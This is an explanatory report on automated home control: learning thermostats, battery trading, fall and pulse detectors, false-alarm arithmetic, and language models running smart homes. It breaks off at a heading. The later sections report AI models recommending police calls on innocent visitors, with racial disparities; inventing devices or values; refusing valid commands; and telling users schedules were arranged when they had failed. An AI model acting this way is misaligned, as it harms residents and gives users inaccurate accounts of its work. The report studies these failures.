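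Cameras can detect a person who is sitting still, but their output can also flicker between "occupied" and "unoccupied". *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) tested camera-based detection in a small laboratory and found that this flickering could save energy while making comfort worse. Adding a language model to check the detector's results reduced the errors, and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants fell to 8.59%, from 10.47% under the baseline control. The room had a fixed camera and little variation in who was there, so the result may not carry over to a house, where the method would also require a camera in the mother's bedroom.

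### Wrong readings and lost commands

A thermometer that reads three degrees too high will make a controller hold the house at 17 °C while the display shows 20 °C. Simple thermostats have this weakness too, but a controller that keeps learning can also build the error into its model of the house.

In Indiana, both controllers took the indoor temperature from a sensor in the duct that carries air back to the heat pump, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often reached its target and stopped the heating before the house had warmed as much as the controller had planned. The reinforcement learning controller then updated itself on these misleading results. By the end of the month, its model implied that sunshine cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues suspect that the sensor mismatch and a lack of variety in the data contributed to this error. The controller still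 saved energy.

Lost commands can cause similar damage. If a command for more heat never arrives but the log records it as carried out, the learning system may infer that heating has little effect. A controller with a fixed model would lose only that one action. Communication and measurement failures interrupted the reinforcement learning trial five times, and about seven days were lost in total. The researchers recommend having the thermostat confirm each new setting before the controller learns from the result.

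Software can also try to correct bad readings before acting on them. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (O'Neill and Zhu, 2021) describes a system that generates several estimates of the true temperature, selects the one it rates as most accurate and passes it to a reinforcement learning controller. In experiments, this greatly reduced temperature violations under various sensor faults. The system would not protect the mother in the worked example, where the thermometer is accurate but the occupancy estimate is wrong.

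### From a simulated house to a real one

A controller trained in a simulator learns only from the building and weather conditions that the simulator's designers included. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained a controller on 200 simulated heating seasons in a digital model of a three-floor house in Madrid. They then used it to control the heating in the real, occupied house from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour, it set the temperature of the heat pump's water and opened or closed the underfloor heating valves.

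Some of the differences appeared before the main trial. Two measurements used in training were unavailable in the house, so the team retrained the controller without them. Outdoor humidity and sunshine differed substantially from the weather file, and indoor humidity jumped when people showered with the bathroom door open. The team adjusted the simulated weather and rebuilt part of the model to include the showers, which improved the match between the simulation and the house.

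The valves received their commands over Wi-Fi, and the metal boxes that usually house such equipment can block the signal. If a command failed to get through, a valve could stay in the wrong position until the next decision, half an hour later. Residents also sometimes changed the setting again because the floor had not warmed yet, which could cause unnecessary heating.

The controller generally kept the rooms within the residents' comfort ranges, though a bathroom and dressing area briefly exceeded the upper limit by less than 1 °C. Temperatures often came close to the upper limit even with the valves closed, because spring sunshine through the windows heated the rooms and the system had no way to cool them.

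In the trial, a controller trained in simulation ran a real house for two mild weeks. The trial didn't test the controller in a cold January or compare it with an ordinary controller in the same house. In simulation, one bedroom's temperature fell up to 2 °C below its lower limit in the coldest months. Five of the seven authors work for Georg Fischer, a building equipment company, and they present the system as a commercial controller.

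Electricity tariffs can change abruptly. Suppose a controller has learned to heat the house at two in the morning because electricity was cheap then, and the supplier moves the cheap hours to midday. If the controller's only input is the time of day, it will keep heating at night until someone retrains it, whereas a planner that receives the new prices can adapt the same day.

### Batteries that trade on a forecast

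A battery controller uses the same kind of cost, which is the money spent on buying electricity minus the money earned from selling it. Amber, an Australian electricity retailer, offers software called SmartShift that charges home batteries when wholesale prices are low and sells their electricity when prices are high. Amber says its price forecast uses weather, demand patterns and historical data. For customers with Redback equipment, machine learning predicted the best charging times from a household's solar generation and electricity use, according to the manufacturer's *amber smartshift compatibility*.

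Timing errors can turn a sale into a loss. Imagine that the controller in the example house sells 6 kWh at half past five for 50 cents per kWh because it forecasts that the purchase price will fall by seven o'clock, but the price stays at 60 cents all evening. The family buys the same amount back and loses 60 cents on the trade. If a power cut starts at seven, they also have no stored power for the heat pump because the battery is empty.

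Most of the faults that Amber and the trade press describe involve delivering commands rather than bad forecasts. SolarQuotes' *Amber Electric Races to Upgrade as Tesla Powerwall Demand Surges* reports that rapid growth affected owners' ability to control their Tesla batteries through Amber's app. The company was running into a limit on the rate of commands, and customers' manual commands counted towards it. Amber's *An update for Tesla battery owners* asked customers to avoid manual controls until the company had solved the problem.

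Amber then introduced a new approach that could make batteries discharge briefly during price spikes, even if the owner had switched SmartShift off or set a manual command, according to SolarQuotes' *Can Amber Electric Win Back Tesla Powerwall Customers?*. It could also delay other commands by up to five minutes. Amber said it was working with Tesla to change the unwanted discharging.

Amber's *SmartShift Status* records another failure, in which some 1KOMMA5° inverters did not respond to commands to reduce solar output. Such commands matter when export prices turn negative and a household must pay to send electricity to the grid. In all of these cases, the commands were late, ignored or unwanted by the owner, so a better forecast would not have helped.

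### Savings and comfort in real homes

In the Indiana trial, after adjustment for outdoor temperature, model predictive control used 18.1% less heat pump energy than ordinary operation, and reinforcement learning used 20.9% less. Each controller had only 23 usable days, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 4.4% to 30.9% for model predictive control and from 2.6% to 38.3% for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning trial also took place two years after the others, in a different winter.

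Part of the saving came from keeping the house colder. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C under ordinary operation, 19.1 °C under model predictive control and 18.3 °C under reinforcement learning. When Mulayim and colleagues adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the savings fell to 11.3% for model predictive control and 8.0% for reinforcement learning. These lower figures are the better measure of efficiency, since turning the heating down saves energy without making the system more efficient.

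Comfort varied with the temperatures, and the predicted share of dissatisfied people was 7.3% under ordinary operation, 9.9% under model predictive control and 13.5% under reinforcement learning. The residents reported discomfort three times during the reinforcement learning month. The first was on the second day, when the house had become cold, and the controller then gave comfort more weight. On the other two occasions the house was at 18 °C, as the schedule required, so the residents' stated preference did not match what they wanted on those days.

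In the Texas house, occupancy-based control saved 17.6% of heating and cooling energy, or 1,958 kWh, during the 2023 cooling season. It also prolonged high electricity demand on summer afternoons, which could strain the grid if many homes did the same. Savings were larger in some of the earlier trials that Mulayim and colleagues list. In an experimental Swiss building, one reinforcement learning trial saved 27% over five days, and another saved 26% to 32% over thirty days without loss of comfort. But the four earlier residential trials of reinforcement learning lasted only 43 days in total.

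Labour costs are a practical obstacle. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up their systems in another house would take an engineer six to nine days. A single day could cost more than $1,000, which is as much as a typical home would save on energy in several years. Companies therefore have a strong reason to automate the set-up, but then no engineer would check whether the sensor covers the mother's bed.

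### What the cost leaves out

A controller with accurate readings can still leave people cold if its cost function gives too little weight to their comfort. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tested three control methods with twelve different weights for discomfort in a simulated Brussels house with a heat pump and underfloor heating. At the lowest weights, not heating at all minimized the cost function. Over two-week test periods outside summer, this left the house about seven degrees outside its comfort limits on average.

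The weight given to comfort mattered more than the choice of method. At the highest of the twelve weights, the three methods' energy use differed by no more than 2%. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 increased the two reinforcement learning methods' energy use by 5% and 9%, but cut their comfort violations to about a seventh. Designers could therefore avoid much of the discomfort with a modest increase in energy use, at least in this simulation, which used perfect forecasts and one building.

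The form of the penalty also matters. The Indiana and Brussels formulas give the same penalty to ten hours at one degree too cold as to one hour at ten degrees too cold, although the second is much harder on a frail person. The Madrid formula averages discomfort over all the heated zones. With seven zones, one bedroom seven degrees too cold counts the same as a whole house one degree too cold. The average gives that bedroom no more weight than an empty room, even if the mother is in it.

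None of these formulas includes health. Cold can raise blood pressure and worsen heart and lung disease, and long exposure can cause hypothermia even indoors. Overheating can lead to dehydration and heatstroke. Older and ill people are at greater risk from both. The comfort scores don't measure these risks. They predict how many people would be dissatisfied, using assumptions about clothing and activity that may not fit someone who is ill in bed.

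The field trials each covered a single house and measured energy, temperature and comfort, but not illness. It remains unknown how often learned control makes people ill, or whether it could protect them by keeping temperatures steadier than an ordinary thermostat does. In Indiana, residents who felt cold could fill in a survey. The mother might be asleep or too weak to reach the thermostat, so her not complaining would not show that she was warm enough.

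## How often do home alarms and emergency detectors get it wrong?

The family in the example house could install a fall detector in the mother's room to alert somebody if she fell at night. Such a detector turns its sensor readings into a score, based for example on how suddenly a warm shape dropped, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms when she drops heavily into an armchair, while a high one may miss her sliding slowly down a wall. A better sensor or model can reduce both kinds of error, but somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a sensible choice depends on how rare the emergency is.

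### The arithmetic of rare events

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that it catches. Its false alarm rate is the number of alarms it raises per day or year when nothing has happened. The person who has to get out of bed cares more about the share of alarms that are real:

share of alarms that are real = s · r / (s · r + f)

Here s is the sensitivity, r is the number of emergencies a year and f is the number of false alarms a year. Suppose a detector catches 95% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days, or about once every 2.7 years. The table shows what to expect over a hundred years if the detector is for falls that happen once every two years, or for break-ins that happen once every hundred years.

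| Over 100 years | Falls | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 50 | 1 |
| Real events caught | 47.5 | 0.95 |
| False alarms | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 57% | 2.5% |

The detector is equally accurate for falls and break-ins, but a family should usually believe its fall alarms and doubt its break-in alarms. Even if it caught every break-in, the share of break-in alarms that are real would rise only from 2.5% to 2.7%. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but they would have to drop to about one every 137 years before a break-in alarm was as believable as a fall alarm.

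One fall in two years is a reasonable guess for the mother. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 45% of people over 80 fall at least once a year. One false alarm in 2.7 years is optimistic, and researchers have not shown that any of the fall detectors described below achieves a rate that low in a home.

### Falls in the laboratory and at home

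Most tests of fall detectors use healthy young volunteers who fall on purpose, because real falls are rare and hard to record. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimated that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of recording. But volunteers know that the fall is coming and that the landing is safe, so the reflexes that normally soften a fall may not appear, and the sensor records a different movement.

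Thirteen published fall-detection methods caught an average of 91% of simulated falls but only 57% when researchers tested them on recordings of real falls, Broadley and colleagues report. That test included only 29 real falls, and the methods raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day, according to Junca and Junca (2026) in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*. Even at three a day, someone who falls once in two years would get more than 3,000 false alarms for each fall detected.

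Small samples can make a detector look better than it is. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a wearable system that detected 8 of 10 unplanned falls by older adults. With so few falls, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from under half to nearly 100%. The system also raised no false alarms in about 28.5 hours of recordings from young adults, but a detector that averages two false alarms a day could also raise none in that time.

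Percentages can mislead too, because a detector that runs all day makes many decisions. *MicroNAS* (2025) describes a wearable detector for people who have lost part of a leg. It would catch 97 of 100 falls, but it would also raise 936 false alarms during 16 hours of wear each day. Even a person who fell once a week would get more than 6,000 false alarms for each real one.

*TaFall* (2026) presents a more accurate detector, which uses a cheap heat sensor to estimate whether a person is losing their balance. It caught 98.26% of staged falls, all by volunteers aged 20 to 39. The researchers then tested it for 27 days in three bedrooms and a living room at two care facilities for older people, and reported a false alarm rate of 0.00126%. A family can't interpret that rate without knowing what it is a percentage of. The prototype can process 20 images a second, or 1.7 million a day. If each image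 counted as one decision, 0.00126% would be about 22 wrong decisions a day in each room. The number of alarms could be far lower, because the system ignored images in which it found nobody, and several wrong decisions in a row might produce only one alarm.

Those false alarms had causes that could also occur in the mother's room. Some came from hot objects or from a person bending to pick something up. In another case, someone left the sensor's view and the system mistook the warm patch they had left on the bed for a body.

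### Asking a language model whether someone fell

Junca and Junca tested how well a current language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judges possible falls. They work for Senecta, which makes the device in the study. A thermal camera and a microphone record a room continuously, and a simple program checks the recording for sudden movement, usually together with a sharp sound. When the program detects this, it sends a short clip to Gemini with instructions to report a fall only if it is very certain that an upright person collapsed onto the floor. If Gemini reports a fall, the device asks aloud whether the person is all right.

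The home test used eight days of recordings from one occupied bedroom in September 2026. The researchers staged falls there and compared Gemini with two conventional detectors built from laboratory recordings.

| Detector | Staged falls caught in the laboratory | Visible staged falls caught at home | False alarms in ordinary life at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, original instructions | 69% | 4 of 9 | None in 76 hours |
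| Gemini, one sentence removed | 83% | 9 of 9 | None in a sample of 73 clips |
| Hand-written rule | 94% | 7 of 9 | 23.9 a day |
| Trained classifier | 100% | 6 of 9 | 14.2 a day |

The trained classifier did best by a wide margin in the laboratory, but it raised 14 false alarms a day, which no family would tolerate. Gemini raised no false alarms but missed more than half of the visible falls.

One sentence in Gemini's instructions caused most of those misses. It said that a person who goes out of view, for instance behind furniture, has not fallen. The researchers had written it for a low camera behind a bed, where an earlier version of the instructions had led Gemini to report falls it could not see. But Gemini also applied it to people lying at the edge of the picture. In several cases Gemini described someone losing their balance and collapsing, then concluded that this didn't count as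 a fall. Without the sentence, Gemini caught all nine visible falls and 13 of 15 hidden ones, but it also reported a fall both times someone deliberately lay down on the floor.

A written instruction can therefore act as a threshold, but it is harder to adjust. An engineer who raises a numerical threshold expects the system to miss more emergencies, but is less likely to expect that a sensible-sounding sentence about furniture will make it overlook a woman lying in plain sight at the edge of the picture.

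The device also depends on recording the fall as it happens. Gemini reported no fall in any of the 22 clips that began with someone already on the floor. A quiet, slow collapse in a busy room may not trigger a clip, and the study did not measure how often that happens. In the laboratory test, sending the same request twice changed the answer for 4% of the clips. Google's service also slowed during the study, from about 9 seconds a request to between 50 and 170, and sometimes gave no answer.

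Zero false alarms in 76 hours is encouraging, but Junca and Junca calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 a day. Showing that the rate was below one per thousand days would take roughly 3,000 days without a false alarm. That would mean testing for eight years in one bedroom or about a month in a hundred homes, which a manufacturer could manage.

### Watches that call an ambulance

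A false alarm has more serious consequences when the device contacts the emergency services by itself. Google's Pixel Watch 3 can do this when it detects that the wearer has no pulse. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes the steps involved. The watch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, and first looks for a sudden, large drop in the signal while the arm is still. A learned model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped, and additional light sensors check for a weak pulse. If all of these checks indicate a lost pulse, the watch vibrates and shows a message that the wearer can dismiss by pressing a button or moving the wrist. It then repeats the alert with sound, and after 35 seconds without a response it attempts to call for help.

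A commercial smartwatch detected 67.23% of simulated losses of pulse (95% confidence interval: 64.32% to 70.05%) in tests by Shah, Chen and colleagues (*Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers simulated the loss by cutting off blood flow to the arm, after finding that this produced a signal similar to that of patients whose hearts doctors had briefly stopped while testing implanted defibrillators.

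In everyday wear, the watch made one unintended emergency call per 21.67 years of use. This rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single call, and by the usual statistical method the true rate could be anywhere from one call in about four years to one in more than 800. The check-in matters a great deal. In one of the studies, wearers dismissed it 15 of the 16 times it appeared.

If a million people wore the watch, their watches would make about 46,000 unintended calls a year, at one per wearer every 21.67 years. Shah and Sunshine say that recording hundreds of real cases would take millions of person-years, which suggests very roughly one case per 10,000 person-years. At that rate, only about one automatic call in 700 would be for a real loss of pulse.

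These false calls may still be worth it, because a cardiac arrest that nobody sees is so often fatal. In the Seattle area, 4% of people survive an unwitnessed arrest, compared with 20% when somebody sees it. It would be hard to justify as many false calls to avoid missing a break-in. Jake Sunshine, one of the watch's developers, has since said that the false alarm rate was lower after launch than in the studies and that emergency services had not complained about excess calls. *Loss of Pulse* (2026), an article from UniSR, a university in Milan, reports his remarks but gives no figure.

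Google does not intend the feature for people with existing heart conditions. This could exclude the mother, although her risk may be higher than anyone else's in the house. Excluding these people also makes real events rarer among the intended users, which further lowers the share of calls that are real.

A pulse detector without Google's long series of checks can produce many more false detections. *Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* (Demirel, Akay and colleagues, 2026) reports a research system that was up to 97.1% accurate in tests on 20 people, but it produced one false detection an hour, which would be nearly 9,000 a year with constant wear.

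Evidence from real cardiac arrests is only beginning to appear. *Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* describes a patient whose heart stopped outside hospital while wearing a wristband. A data scientist who hadn't been told about the arrest later ran the recording through a detection program, which detected it. Because the program was not monitoring the patient at the time, the case shows that the wristband recorded a detectable signal, but doesn't show that help would have come sooner. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, 2026) describes another single case and notes that most such programs were developed using simulated or induced arrests.

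Google has also introduced a detector for people who stop breathing. In *How your Pixel Watch steps in if you stop breathing*, Google says it tested the detector on hundreds of thousands of hours of data. Every 100,000 hours covers only about eleven years of one person's life, and for an emergency this rare, it takes hundreds of thousands of hours to observe even a few false calls.

Ordinary activities can fool a detector in ways its designers didn't plan for. Apple's automatic crash detection mistook skiing and roller coaster rides for accidents, according to heise online's *Google Pixel Watch 3 detects cardiac arrest and alerts rescuers*. The Björn Steiger Foundation, a German charity concerned with emergency care, warns that false calls from fall detectors in watches also tie up emergency services. Even a false call that lasts only a minute may keep someone else waiting for an operator.

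### Smoke, carbon monoxide and burglars

Burnt toast is much more common than a house fire, so even a good smoke alarm near a kitchen will mostly sound when there is no fire. This is tolerable as long as somebody is home to check the kitchen. People cannot check for carbon monoxide this way, because they cannot see or smell it. If a carbon monoxide alarm sounds at night and the family finds nothing wrong, they may decide that it is faulty and go back to bed. The gas can also make them drowsy and confused, which may impair their judgment.

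A button that silences false alarms discourages people from taking out the battery, but it creates another way to miss a real fire. Nest Labs ran into this problem with the Nest Protect, a combined smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that owners could silence by waving an arm underneath. The company found in testing that other movements could activate the feature by accident, so people hurrying about below the alarm in a real fire might have delayed its warning.

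Nest stopped selling the product in April 2014 and switched off the gesture with a software update. In May, it issued a formal recall with the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Owners could keep their alarms, but an alarm needed an internet connection to receive the update. Anyone who had never connected their alarm was still exposed to the fault until they connected it or stopped using it.

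The gesture feature was itself a detector, so it could miss a wave or detect one that hadn't happened. A false detection could silence a working smoke alarm during a fire. Any automatic way of dismissing alarms carries this risk, including the wrist movement that cancels a Pixel Watch's emergency call.

Burglar alarms are the hardest to interpret, because break-ins are rare and the alarm matters most when nobody is at home to check. Suppose a man is in a hotel when his phone reports movement in his hall at home. His mother-in-law getting her glasses is a far more likely cause than a burglar. Some police forces won't send officers to an automatic alarm unless a person, a camera or a second sensor confirms it. This policy saves many wasted trips but gives real burglars more time.

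A motion sensor can detect real movement and still send a useless alert. *Google Home error warns users of movement even when they're at home* (McNeal, 2026) describes complaints in September 2026 from Google Home users who got many motion alerts while they were at home. The first user to report the problem said it later went away. The complaints were posted on an internet forum, so they don't show how many homes were affected. But a family that gets an alert every few minutes will probably turn alerts off, and may forget to turn them back on before going on holiday.

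### Cameras that interpret what they see

A camera could help prevent false alarms by distinguishing a burglar from a family member. A person can also check its conclusion against the picture, provided they look before the system acts.

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested how language models judged home security footage. They paid people to label what happened in 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras had posted online in 2019. About 39% showed an actual or attempted theft or break-in. The rest showed people waiting at a door, leaving or talking to a resident. The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet still images from each video, described as showing an unfamiliar person near someone's home. In separate requests, they asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether someone should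 call the police.

The models rarely answered that a crime was happening. Gemini never did, and Claude did in about 12% of its answers. Yet when no crime had occurred, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. The figure for GPT-4 excludes the roughly four in five requests it refused to answer. In one example, GPT-4 described a person reading papers at a door as doing nothing criminal, but when asked about the police, it recommended calling them because the person might be stealing mail.

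Claude's recommendations depended little on whether a video showed a crime. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, it recommended calling the police for 45.4% of the videos that showed a crime and 45.1% of those that did not. All three models were more likely to recommend calling the police at night.

Jain and colleagues also found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police for videos from areas with more white residents, after accounting for the activity, the time of day and other factors. They had not told the models where the videos came from. Darker skin did not make a recommendation to call the police more likely. The measured factors explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the answers, leaving most of it unexplained.

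Nearly every visitor to an ordinary porch is innocent, so most alerts can be false alarms even if the model seldom makes mistakes. With ten innocent visitors a week, a model that recommended calling the police on 11.9% of them would do so about once a week, and a model that did so for 43.0% would do so about four times. The real rates might be lower, because people tend to post videos that already look suspicious to them.

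These results are from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three, so they don't show how Gemini for Home would judge the same videos today. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) still lists inconsistent use of social norms as a weakness of language models, but it cites Jain and colleagues for this and adds no new test. The fall study is more recent, and in it a newer Gemini made the opposite mistake, failing to report something it should have. The two studies gave the models different tasks and instructions, so they can't show whether models in general have become more cautious.

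The evidence on Gemini for Home itself is anecdotal. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reports an Australian user's complaint that it labelled kangaroos and wallabies as people and cats as raccoons. Australia has no wild raccoons, and the user had set the location correctly. At other times, Gemini did recognise a kangaroo. One person's complaint can't show how often such errors happen, though it is consistent with a system trained on more images of American gardens than Australian ones.

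Since May 2026, a home camera that mislabels what it sees has been able to set off an automated routine as well as send a mistaken alert. Engadget reports that Gemini could already recognise events such as breaking glass or someone dropping a package, and that Google was offering the new camera triggers to most existing users in 19 countries. If a homeowner sets the lights and a siren to come on when a person enters the back garden at night, a wallaby mistaken for a person could set them off and wake the neighbours. If he instead relies on the camera to notice his mother-in-law falling by the shed and it misses the fall, he gets no message and has no reason to check on her.

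How serious a misreading is depends on what the routine does. Turning on a porch light for a cat is harmless, but unlocking a door for a stranger mistaken for a relative can be harmful. A routine that unlocks doors should therefore need much stronger evidence than a camera's label. If a language model also chooses the commands, it can add more errors.

### Which error does more harm?

A family deciding whether to act on an alarm needs to compare the harm of ignoring a real emergency with the cost of responding to a false one. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, responding makes sense when:

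p · harm of ignoring a real emergency > (1 − p) · cost of a false response

For the break-in alarm in the first table, p is 2.5%, so a response is worthwhile only if ignoring a real break-in would be at least 38 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Looking at a camera picture easily passes this test. Sending armed police may not, because it can do much more harm than wasting an officer's time. Officers who expect a burglar might find the mother in a dark hallway, or a neighbour who has come to feed the cat. The mother may not hear an order to stop, and the officers may mistake a walking stick for a weapon.

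A missed fall can be just as serious. People who cannot get up may develop dehydration, pneumonia or hypothermia, and some die. In a study of people over 90 that Junca and Junca cite, about 80% of those who fell were unable to get up without help after at least one fall, and three in ten lay on the floor for an hour or more. Most were alone at the time, and few used their call alarms. An automatic detector that catches only half of such falls could still help, provided nobody stops checking on the person because the detector is there.

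A device that checks with the resident before calling an ambulance can be set to a more sensitive threshold, because many more false alarms are tolerable when each one only prompts the question "Are you okay?" But this check can also fail. A resident who takes out her hearing aids at night might not answer, which would bring an ambulance for nothing. After a fall, she might be confused or embarrassed and say that she is fine, so the device should not treat her answer as proof if she is still on the floor ten minutes later.

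Frequent false alarms also reduce the number of real emergencies that get a response. If a detector catches 95% of falls but the family has learned to ignore half of its alarms, only about 48% of falls bring anyone to the room. A detector that catches 70% of falls would bring help more often if the family always responded to it. Junca and Junca expect a household to switch off a device that interrupts it twice a day, and the device would then detect nothing. In the example house, the husband could switch it off from his phone without telling the mother, and she might still believe that someone would come if she fell.

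## Can a language model be trusted to run a house?

A home assistant that controls the heating and the locks can misunderstand a request or carry it out badly. It might also act against the household to pursue an aim nobody gave it. Researchers have measured the ordinary mistakes in some detail, mostly in simulated homes. There is much less evidence about models acting on their own initiative, and the best-known experiments took place in simulated offices.

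### From a sentence to a command

A language model only produces text, so other software has to describe the house to it and carry out its commands. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reproduces a typical set of instructions for such a model. They list the devices in each room, their current settings and permitted ranges, and the commands the model may use, and they end with the user's request. The model must reply with commands alone, or with an error code if the house lacks the requested device or function.

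If the mother in the example house says "make it warmer", the model has to choose a room, a device, an operation and a temperature, none of which she has specified. It could ask her, but language models often don't. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of AI agents, which are models that take actions through other software. One of those papers found that when a request leaves out a necessary detail, models tend to invent a plausible value.

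Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, tested three language models small enough to run on a computer in the house. Their simulated home had a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony and a lock on the front door. When told to turn off "the light", all three models turned off the one in the living room, although the user could have meant either. When the user asked for a bedroom air conditioner that didn't exist, two models changed the living-room thermostat and the third wrote a command for the nonexistent one. When the user said good night and asked for the front door to be secured, two models wrote commands that the lock would not accept, and the third unlocked the door before locking it.

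Larger models make some of the same mistakes. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which temperature and humidity change gradually, as they do in a real house. In one case, a user wanted the kitchen warmer and asked for the kitchen heat pump. GPT-4.1 ran the living-room heat pump instead of telling the user that the kitchen didn't have one.

GPT-5.1 did best overall of the 18 models in the study. The table gives its success rates, each based on 50 tasks. For an impossible request, success meant recognising the problem and explaining it.

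| Type of request | Possible requests | Impossible requests |
|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 100% | 94% |
| Respond to a vague complaint, such as "it feels sticky" | 80% | 50% |
| Carry out an explicit command | 86% | 92% |
| Do something at a set time | 60% | 100% |
| Do something when an appliance finishes | 72% | 92% |
| Make two appliances finish together | 56% | 44% |

GPT-5.1 was also slow. It took an average of 109 seconds to deal with a vague complaint that it could act on, which may be longer than it takes someone who is cold to walk to the thermostat.

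Scheduling is difficult partly because the model gets no warning when a plan fails. If it sends a faulty command for immediate action, the device returns an error and the model can try again. More than 40% of the successes with explicit commands involved such a recovery. But the scheduling tool confirms only that it has stored the commands. If one later fails, the model receives no error, and it may already have told the user that everything is arranged. Seo and colleagues designed the tool this way because real home platforms have the same limitation.

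Asking GPT-4.1 to check its own schedules barely helped. It repaired at most 18.5% of its failures when an action had to happen after an appliance finished, and none when two appliances had to finish at the same time. When the system immediately reported that a scheduled command had failed, the model recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. A household could therefore benefit more from devices that report failures than from an assistant that checks its own schedules.

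*SMH-Bench* (2026), a newer test by the appliance maker Midea and several universities, confirms the weakness in scheduling. It contains 1,100 tasks in homes ranging from small flats to one with 135 devices, and its scoring also checks that the model left other devices alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 13 models, averaging 85.2% when it could inspect the home before acting. It completed 94% of simple commands but only 64% of tasks that required setting up an automatic rule. It also did worse in larger homes. When it was given a summary of the whole home at the start, it succeeded in 95.3% of tasks in simple homes and 83.8% in the most complex one.

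An error in an automatic rule can do more harm than an error in a single command, because it repeats. If the assistant misunderstands "turn the heating down when we're out" and creates a rule that ignores the mother's room, she may be cold every weekday until someone finds the rule.

### What an F1 score of 86% means

Much of this research builds on *HomeBench*, in which Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. Some requests were valid, some asked for devices or functions that didn't exist, and some mixed the two. The researchers reported the share of requests that a model got entirely right, along with a more forgiving measure called F1:

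precision = correct commands / commands the model gave

recall = correct commands / commands the request required

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical case, the husband asks the assistant to lock the front door, turn off the kitchen lights, set the hall to 18 °C and start a fan that the family doesn't own. The right response is three commands and one refusal. The assistant deals correctly with the lights, the hall and the fan but leaves the front door unlocked all night. Its precision is 100%, since everything it did was right, and its recall is 75%, since it did three of the four things it should have done. Its F1 score is still 86%.

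A lock and a lamp have the same weight in F1. Partly completed requests also earn credit, so F1 can be much higher than the rate of complete success. The table shows results for GPT-4o without worked examples in its instructions, and for o3-mini, the best model overall, with four.

| Type of request | GPT-4o, entirely right | o3-mini with examples, entirely right | o3-mini with examples, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
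| One valid command | 46.7% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| One invalid command | 79.1% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Several valid commands | 13.9% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Several invalid commands | 0.0% | 64.0% | 85.2% |
| Several commands, valid and invalid | 2.1% | 38.5% | 85.6% |

The hardest type of request depended on whether the models were given examples. Without examples, most models did worst on long requests in which every part was invalid. GPT-4o got none of these entirely right, though the test set has only 97 of them. With examples, the best models had the most trouble with mixed requests, where they had to carry out some parts and refuse others.

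The mixed requests contained about 6.2 parts on average. If a model gets each part right 85.6% of the time, and a mistake in one part doesn't affect the others, it will complete a request of that length about 38% of the time, which is almost exactly what o3-mini achieved. The calculation is rough, because the requests varied in length and F1 is not quite the same as accuracy on each part, but it suggests that long requests fail mainly because they offer more chances to make a mistake. The husband would do better to give his four orders separately and check the door himself.

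About a third of GPT-4o's errors were in the format of its answers, such as quotation marks around the name of a heating mode, which a more tolerant program could accept. Other errors would matter in any house. GPT-4o sometimes refused a valid command to brighten a light because the light was off, and sometimes gave commands to devices that did not exist.

Additional training improves scores, but the improvement may not carry over to a different home. Masood and colleagues trained a small model on HomeBench requests that they had reworded to sound more natural, and it got 89.7% entirely right in familiar homes. When they changed the home, the wording or the description of the devices, its accuracy fell to 69.8%. It did especially badly when information about a device's abilities was missing, refusing only 24.5% of the requests it should have refused.

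Their own system, Trail, has the model choose a room, then a device in that room, then an operation. It multiplies the model's confidence in the three choices and does not act if the product is below 0.27. For example, Trail acts if the confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to about 0.50, but not if all three are 0.6, which gives about 0.22. Trail scored 86.2% in familiar conditions and 85.3% in changed ones, a much smaller drop than the trained model's.

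However, Trail uses the same confidence threshold for every device, even though unlocking a door by mistake is far more serious than switching on a lamp by mistake. Its list of valid choices also cannot prevent a poor choice within the list. When asked to make a room at 21 °C "a bit warmer", it set the thermostat to 26 °C.

### Power cuts, faulty sensors and danger to life

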